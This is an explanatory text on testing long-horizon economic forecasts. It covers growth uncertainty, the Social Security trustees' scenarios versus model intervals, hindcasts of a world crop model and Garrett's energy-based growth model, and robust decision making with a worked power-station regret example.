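Experts can allow for things that have never happened before, which don't appear in records of past growth or past forecast errors. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) uses an expert survey alongside Müller and Watson's method to estimate growth in world output per head from 2010 to 2100. Its median is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

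Over 90 years, output per head rises about 2.4-fold if growth is one standard deviation below the median and about 17-fold if it is one standard deviation above. Christensen and colleagues conclude that existing forecasts considerably understate the uncertainty, and that extreme climate change is therefore more likely than most studies assume, since faster growth tends to bring higher emissions.

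Nobody can check this range for decades, and Lunsford and West note that the study did not test its measures of uncertainty on past data. Experts' ranges for energy technology costs were too narrow, as the comparison with simple formulas showed. The growth range is at least wider than those in common use, which is reassuring, but it could still be badly calibrated, and no existing data can test calibration at 90 years.

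### Why high and low scenarios are not intervals

Many agencies publish a high and a low scenario instead of an interval, and readers often treat the range between them as the range of likely outcomes. Lunsford and West checked how far this holds for the US Social Security trustees. The table follows NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022) in comparing the trustees' 2021 assumptions for 2021 to 2045 with 68% intervals from the model that had done best for each variable. The last column shows roughly how likely the outcome is to fall between the trustees' low and high cases, if the model is right and its errors are normally distributed.

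| Annual average, 2021–45 | Trustees' middle case (low to high) | Model's forecast (68% interval) | Chance of falling in the trustees' range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in GDP per head | 1.6% (1.2% to 2.1%) | 1.5% (0.7% to 2.3%) | 42% |
| Productivity growth | 1.6% (1.2% to 1.9%) | 1.5% (1.0% to 2.0%) | 51% |
| Inflation | 2.4% (1.8% to 3.0%) | 2.4% (−0.4% to 5.1%) | 17% |
| Long-term interest rate | 4.1% (3.3% to 5.1%) | 1.0% (−1.7% to 3.7%) | 13% |

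For GDP and productivity, the trustees' ranges are close to 68% intervals, and some of the other models gave almost identical ranges. For inflation and interest rates, the trustees' ranges are much too narrow to serve as intervals. Because the report gives high and low figures for all four, readers would naturally trust the inflation and interest rate ranges about as much as the other two.

One of two objections from an economist at Social Security was that the trustees think the high inflation of the 1970s and 1980s is unlikely to return, so a model fitted to those decades exaggerates the risk. That view was reasonable in early 2021, but US consumer prices rose by about 4.5% a year from 2021 to 2025. Inflation can now average no more than about 2.6% over the remaining 20 years if the 25-year average is to stay within the trustees' upper figure of 3.0%. The trustees have done better on interest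 rates so far. Long-term rates averaged roughly 3.4% over the same five years, which is much closer to the trustees' 4.1% than to the random walk's 1.0%, though still inside the random walk's wide interval.

The economist also objected to judging scenarios by confidence intervals, since the trustees never meant them as such. Lunsford and West accept this, but reply that the scenarios may do exactly what the trustees want while outcomes are still much more likely to fall outside their range for some variables than for others. That is a fair answer, and it leaves users of the scenarios to find out which variables those are.

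The EIA's scenarios have done even worse as ranges. In the editions that Kaack and colleagues tested, the range from the lowest to the highest scenario contained only 14% of outcomes on average. Its width also changed greatly between editions, varying partly with the number of scenarios the EIA published. US government estimates of the social cost of carbon relied on five scenarios for population, GDP and emissions. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports that critics faulted these scenarios, too, for not covering the true uncertainty. That study instead used projections with explicit probabilities.

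Scenarios can also span too wide a range when they combine several unfavourable assumptions. Suppose a pension scheme's costs depend equally on three unrelated quantities, and the high-cost scenario sets each one standard deviation on the bad side. If each standard deviation counts as one unit, the total is three units above the middle case. But unrelated errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √3, or about 1.7 units. The chance of a result at least as bad as the scenario is therefore about 4%, compared with 16% for each quantity alone. The same pair of scenarios can thus be too wide for the scheme's overall costs even when it is too narrow for inflation.

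## Choosing, testing and using a method

The main ways to forecast decades ahead are to extend a trend, to build a structural model, which represents causes such as prices and technology, and to write a set of scenarios. The best choice depends on what the forecast is for.

### Trend, model or scenarios

If the user needs a single figure, such as national electricity use in 2050, a trend is the best place to start. Simple rules are hard to beat on accuracy, as the records for energy use, technology costs and GDP growth show. A trend also takes little work to produce, and anyone can check it. FAO bases its long-range food projections on accounting, trends and expert judgement rather than a full market model. Hertel, Baldos and van der Mensbrugghe report in *Predicting Long Term Food Demand, Cropland Use and Prices* that FAO's 1984 projection of world cereal output in 2000 was only 2% too high.

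A structural model can show what would happen if fuel prices doubled or a government taxed fertiliser, which a trend cannot, but only if it includes the relevant response. Hertel and colleagues compared the models that researchers use to project farming to 2050, and many leave out important responses. FAO and the modellers behind GCAM fix food consumption in advance, so people in their projections never eat less when food becomes more expensive. In several other models, farmers cannot use more fertiliser or labour on each hectare when land is scarce, so they tend to meet extra demand by farming new land. Such differences help explain why projected growth in crop output from 2005 to 2050 ranges from 60% to over 100%. Before paying for a model, a client should ask which responses it includes and what evidence supports the size of each.

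A forecaster can also combine a trend with a model. Suppose a trend puts energy use in 2050 at 100 units, while a model gives 120 units without a new fuel tax and 102 with it. Both of the model's figures may be too high, but its estimate that the tax cuts energy use by 15% could still be sound. Applying that 15% cut to the trend gives 85 units.

Scenarios suit decisions that depend on something nobody can defend a probability for, such as an untried technology or a change of political system. They can also prepare an organisation for events it doesn't expect. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) credit scenario planning with helping Shell react quickly when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s. But they consider any choice of three or four scenarios arbitrary, and note that people prefer scenarios with one dramatic event to those in which small changes add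 up. Scenario planners also have no systematic way to compare policies across their scenarios.

### What a hindcast should involve

Whichever method the client prefers, it should have to pass a hindcast first. A good one has these steps:

1. Choose a start date at least as far back as the forecast will look ahead, and set aside all later data. A forecast for 2050 needs a test that starts in about 2000 or earlier.
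2. Estimate the model's parameters from the earlier data only, and start from the figures that people had at the time.
3. Run the model with the population, incomes and policies that actually followed, to test its equations. Then run it with the values that forecasters expected at the time, to test the forecast that a user would really have received.
4. Give a naive benchmark the same information and compare the errors.
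5. Repeat the test from other start dates, because one good result may be luck. Report the results for regions and products as well as the totals.
6. Switch off one part of the model at a time. If the fit doesn't get worse, the test provides no evidence for that part.

A model's close fit to the data used to tune it is much weaker evidence than a close fit to data not used for tuning. Suppose output was 100 in year 0, 110 in year 10 and 130 in year 20. The curve 100 + 0.5t + 0.05t², where t is the year, passes exactly through all three points and gives 250 for year 50. Steady growth of 1.3% a year misses the middle point by 4 and gives 193 for year 50. The curve's perfect fit is no reason to prefer 250, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through any three such points. The refitted version of World3, with 35 adjusted parameters, has the same weakness.

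### A farm model tested on 1961 to 2006

In *Looking back to move forward*, Hertel and Baldos ran a hindcast with SIMPLE, the model of world crop markets they later used to forecast falling food prices. They fed in the actual growth of population, income per head and total factor productivity from 1961 to 2006, and used the model to calculate output, yields, cropland and prices.

They did not compare the results with a benchmark, so the table adds one. The benchmark holds crop output per head, cropland and the real crop price at their 1961 levels and uses actual population growth. Skill is measured in logarithms.

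| World change, 1961–2006 | Model | Actual | Naive forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop output | +206% | +196% | +115% | 0.90 |
| Yield per hectare | +162% | +156% | +115% | 0.87 |
| Cropland | +17% | +16% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Real crop price | −24% | −29% | 0% | 0.80 |

These results are excellent for a 45-year period, but the test was easier than a real forecast. Researchers calculate total factor productivity from output and inputs, so the actual productivity figures used in the test partly reflect the output being predicted. Hertel and Baldos also tuned the model on 2001 to 2006, the last years of the test period, using parameters nobody could have known in 1961. They then ran it backwards to 1961 to find a starting point before running it forwards. Still, the test shows that one set of responses to prices and incomes can account for a tripling of world crop output, which is more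 than most modellers have shown.

The regional results were poor, with modelled output close to the data only in East Asia and the Pacific. Modelled yields grew far too little in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and too much in Europe and Central Asia, and in some regions cropland expanded in the model but shrank in reality. Hertel and Baldos suggest two reasons within the model. The model treats technical change as making all inputs equally more productive, whereas the new wheat and rice varieties in South Asia needed much more fertiliser and irrigation. It also assumes a single world market, although trade barriers and bad roads cut many farmers off from it.

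For their 2016 forecast, Baldos and Hertel used a version of the model that partly separated domestic markets from the world market. This improved the regional fit, but the model now produced a 180% rise in world output, compared with 204% in the data they were using by then. They made the change after seeing where the first version failed, so 1961 to 2006 is no longer a fully independent test of the model.

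In the most useful runs of the original test, Hertel and Baldos changed the model to copy assumptions common in other models.

| Change to the model | Result for the world, 1961–2006 |
|---|---|
| Food consumption per head stays fixed | Output grows too little, prices fall sharply and cropland shrinks |
| Demand stays as sensitive to income as people grow richer | Output and cropland grow too much, and prices fall only about half as far as they did |
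| Land and other inputs respond only as much as they would within five years | Prices rise |
| Farmers cannot raise yields by using more of other inputs | Cropland grows by over 40%, and prices hardly change |
| Food consumption per head stays fixed, yields follow their actual path and do not respond to prices | Cropland shrinks and prices rise, both the opposite of what happened |

In the last run, the model had the correct yields but still got the direction of both prices and cropland wrong. Even a forecaster who knows future yields exactly therefore can't safely predict prices or land use without modelling how people respond to prices. The third run illustrates a common mistake in long-range models, which is to use supply responses estimated from year-to-year data. Over decades, farmers can clear land, buy machinery or leave farming, so the long-run response is much larger.

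The model run in which farmers couldn't raise yields by using more inputs failed because using more inputs accounted for much of the past growth in yields. Baldos and Hertel (2014), in *Bursting the Bubble*, attribute about 40% of the modelled growth in yields to using more inputs and 60% to better technology.

All these runs kept productivity growth at its actual rate. The closest thing to removing it is a run without the gains from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties in poor countries. *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions* describes this run and finds that the gains reduced the expansion of cropland by 10%, but warns that the model ignores how much land is physically available. In a similar run, Baldos and Hertel (2014) found in *Revisiting the Historical Green Revolution* that people would have eaten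 about 240 fewer kilocalories a day, roughly a tenth of the 2006 average. Without any productivity growth, the model would also have got the direction of prices wrong, because in Baldos and Hertel's breakdown productivity pushed prices down by more than population and income together pushed them up.

### A hindcast of world growth from energy use

*Long-run evolution of the global economy* (Garrett, 2015) tested a very different model, which treats the world economy as a physical system that grows by consuming energy. Garrett, an atmospheric scientist, defines the world's wealth as the sum of all its past output, adjusted for inflation. From 1970 to 2010, energy use rose almost exactly in proportion to this sum.

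Let r be the current year's output divided by accumulated wealth. Wealth then grows at the rate r, and output grows at r plus the growth rate of r. Garrett assumes that technical change, at a rate τ, raises r, while diminishing returns lower it:

growth rate of r = τ − 2r

growth rate of output = τ − r

Between 1950 and 1960, r averaged 0.9% and grew by 3.3% a year, so τ was 3.3 + 2 × 0.9, or 5.1%. Garrett held τ at that value and started the model in 1960 with r at 1.0%. In the model, output grows by 4.1% a year at first, then more slowly as r rises towards half of τ.

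The model's growth rate for 2000 to 2010 was 2.8% a year. Actual growth was 2.6%, and extending the growth rate of the 1950s would have given a forecast of 4.0%. Garrett reports a skill of 91%. However, the model's rate reaches 2.8% only in 2010 and averages 2.9% over the decade, so a stricter calculation using that average gives a skill of about 80%.

This is a better test than the farm model's in one respect, because Garrett estimated τ only from years before the start date and used no later inputs. But he wrote the equations knowing that growth had slowed, and he reports only one start date. The benchmark is also weak, because growth was exceptionally fast in the 1950s. By Maddison's estimates, world output grew by roughly 2.4% a year from 1900 to 1960, and extending that rate would have been about as accurate as Garrett's model for 2000 to 2010.

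Garrett's model does better on the level of output. Its growth path multiplies output by about 5.4 between 1960 and 2010, and actual output rose nearly sixfold. Steady growth of 2.4% a year would have multiplied it by only 3.3, and 4% a year by 7.1. But a forecaster who let growth fade from 4% to 2.4% over the fifty years would have predicted an almost fivefold rise without any theory about energy. So although the hindcast is good evidence that very fast growth fades, it is only weak evidence for Garrett's explanation.

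The value of τ is a more serious problem. Garrett also estimated it directly, from changes in fuel reserves, in the energy needed to obtain raw materials and in how fast things wear out. This gave 7.0% a year for 1950–70 but 3.5% for 1950–2010. The same equations give growth in 2010 of about 2% with τ at 3.5%, and about 3.7% with τ at 7.0%. The accurate result depends on a fitted value of τ that the direct estimates don't support.

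Garrett doubts that the fitted value of τ will work for the coming century, because the burst of oil and gas discoveries after the Second World War is largely over. But with τ unchanged, the formula gives growth of about 2.7% a year from 2010 to 2024, close to the world economy's actual growth of about 2.8%.

### Planning for a forecast that may be wrong

Even a method that passes its hindcast can fail later, so a user should also know what to do if the forecast is wrong. Lempert and colleagues propose robust decision making for cases where analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of different outcomes. They call this deep uncertainty. With this method, planners look for a plan that does reasonably well in many futures, instead of the usual approach of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it.

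Planners first list the possible plans, the uncertainties outside their control and the measures of success. A computer model then combines the plans and uncertainties into hundreds to millions of cases. The model has to produce a wide enough variety of cases, but it doesn't have to predict which one will happen. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than leave out one that matters, since planners can remove an implausible case later if the decision depends on it.

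For each future, the computer calculates a plan's regret, which is how much worse the plan does than the best available plan for that future:

regret = result of the best plan − result of this plan

A robust plan has low regret in most futures and by most measures of success. Planners search for the futures in which a promising plan has high regret, change the plan to deal with them, and search again. They often add a signpost, an observation chosen in advance that triggers a different course of action.

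Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. They rejected several plans before arriving at one with ten-year environmental targets, which governments would pursue through yearly policy changes as long as the costs stayed below a limit. This plan did well by four measures of success in a wide range of futures. They then asked colleagues to invent surprises and tested the plan against those too. They present the work as a demonstration because their model was too simple to support policy advice.

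### Two plans and three futures

Suppose an electricity company has to plan for the next 25 years. It can build one large power station now or add small ones as demand grows. Demand could stay flat or grow by 1.5% or 3% a year. The table gives invented total costs in billions of dollars, including the cost of any shortages, with regret in brackets.

| | Flat demand | 1.5% growth | 3% growth | Largest regret |
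|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large station now | 10 (8) | 10 (3) | 10 (0) | 8 |
| Small stations as needed | 2 (0) | 7 (0) | 16 (6) | 6 |
| Small stations with a signpost | 2.5 (0.5) | 7.5 (0.5) | 12 (2) | 2 |

A company that trusted a forecast of 3% growth would build the large station and waste $8 billion if demand stayed flat. Small stations have a lower maximum regret, but they fail if demand grows quickly, because the company keeps adding too little capacity, too late.

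The third row adds a signpost to deal with that failure. The company spends an extra $0.5 billion on a site and permits for a large station, and builds it only if demand grows by more than 2% a year for five years. This costs slightly more than small stations alone in two of the futures but saves $4 billion in the third. But a signpost has to leave enough time to act. If the large station took ten years to build, five years would be too long to wait before starting.

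The next step is to look for a future in which the improved plan fails. Suppose demand grows by 3% a year for five years and then stops. The signpost triggers, and the company spends $12 billion when small stations would have cost perhaps $4 billion. That is a regret of $8 billion, as bad as the worst case for the large station. The company could reduce this risk by also requiring signed contracts from large new customers before it builds.

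### Can planners do without probabilities?

Critics can object that scenarios without probabilities, such as EIA's eleven cases, leave users to guess the probabilities themselves. A company that builds only small power stations is acting as if rapid growth is unlikely, even if nobody has estimated the odds. Users may also know less about the subject than the forecasters do.

Choosing the plan whose maximum regret is lowest doesn't avoid the problem, because a very unlikely future can determine the choice. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, when a group uses the rule, an opinion held by one person can count as much as one held by a hundred, and people can manipulate the result by misstating their views.

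Lempert and colleagues argue that using probabilities for the distant future is often worse than using none. Nobody knows the chance of a radical invention or a political revolution, and experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. In a public dispute, each side tends to choose the probabilities that favour its own policy. Lempert and colleagues therefore prefer to use probabilities late in the analysis, when only a few uncertainties still matter, and to ask how different those probabilities would have to be to change the decision.

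The electricity company can do this with the first two plans. If flat demand and 1.5% growth are equally likely, small stations are cheaper on average unless the chance of 3% growth is above 48%. That threshold falls to 33% if the company rules out flat demand, and rises to 57% if it rules out 1.5% growth instead. Managers who disagree about the odds can still agree on small stations if they all put the chance of 3% growth below a third. With flat demand and 1.5% growth again the only alternatives, the signpost is worth its cost if the chance of 3% growth is above 11%.

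This is a good reply when planners are choosing between a few plans, especially plans they can change later. It is less helpful to a pension trustee who has to report one expected deficit, or to a government that needs a single value for the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The method still requires some judgements of likelihood, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Lempert and colleagues give the example of leaving out futures in which the economy grows by more than 4% a year throughout the century, because such growth is unlikely. Where tested prediction intervals exist, as they do for average GDP growth over 10 to 25 years, planners should use them to assign probabilities, and reserve futures without probabilities for inventions, wars and changes in the law.
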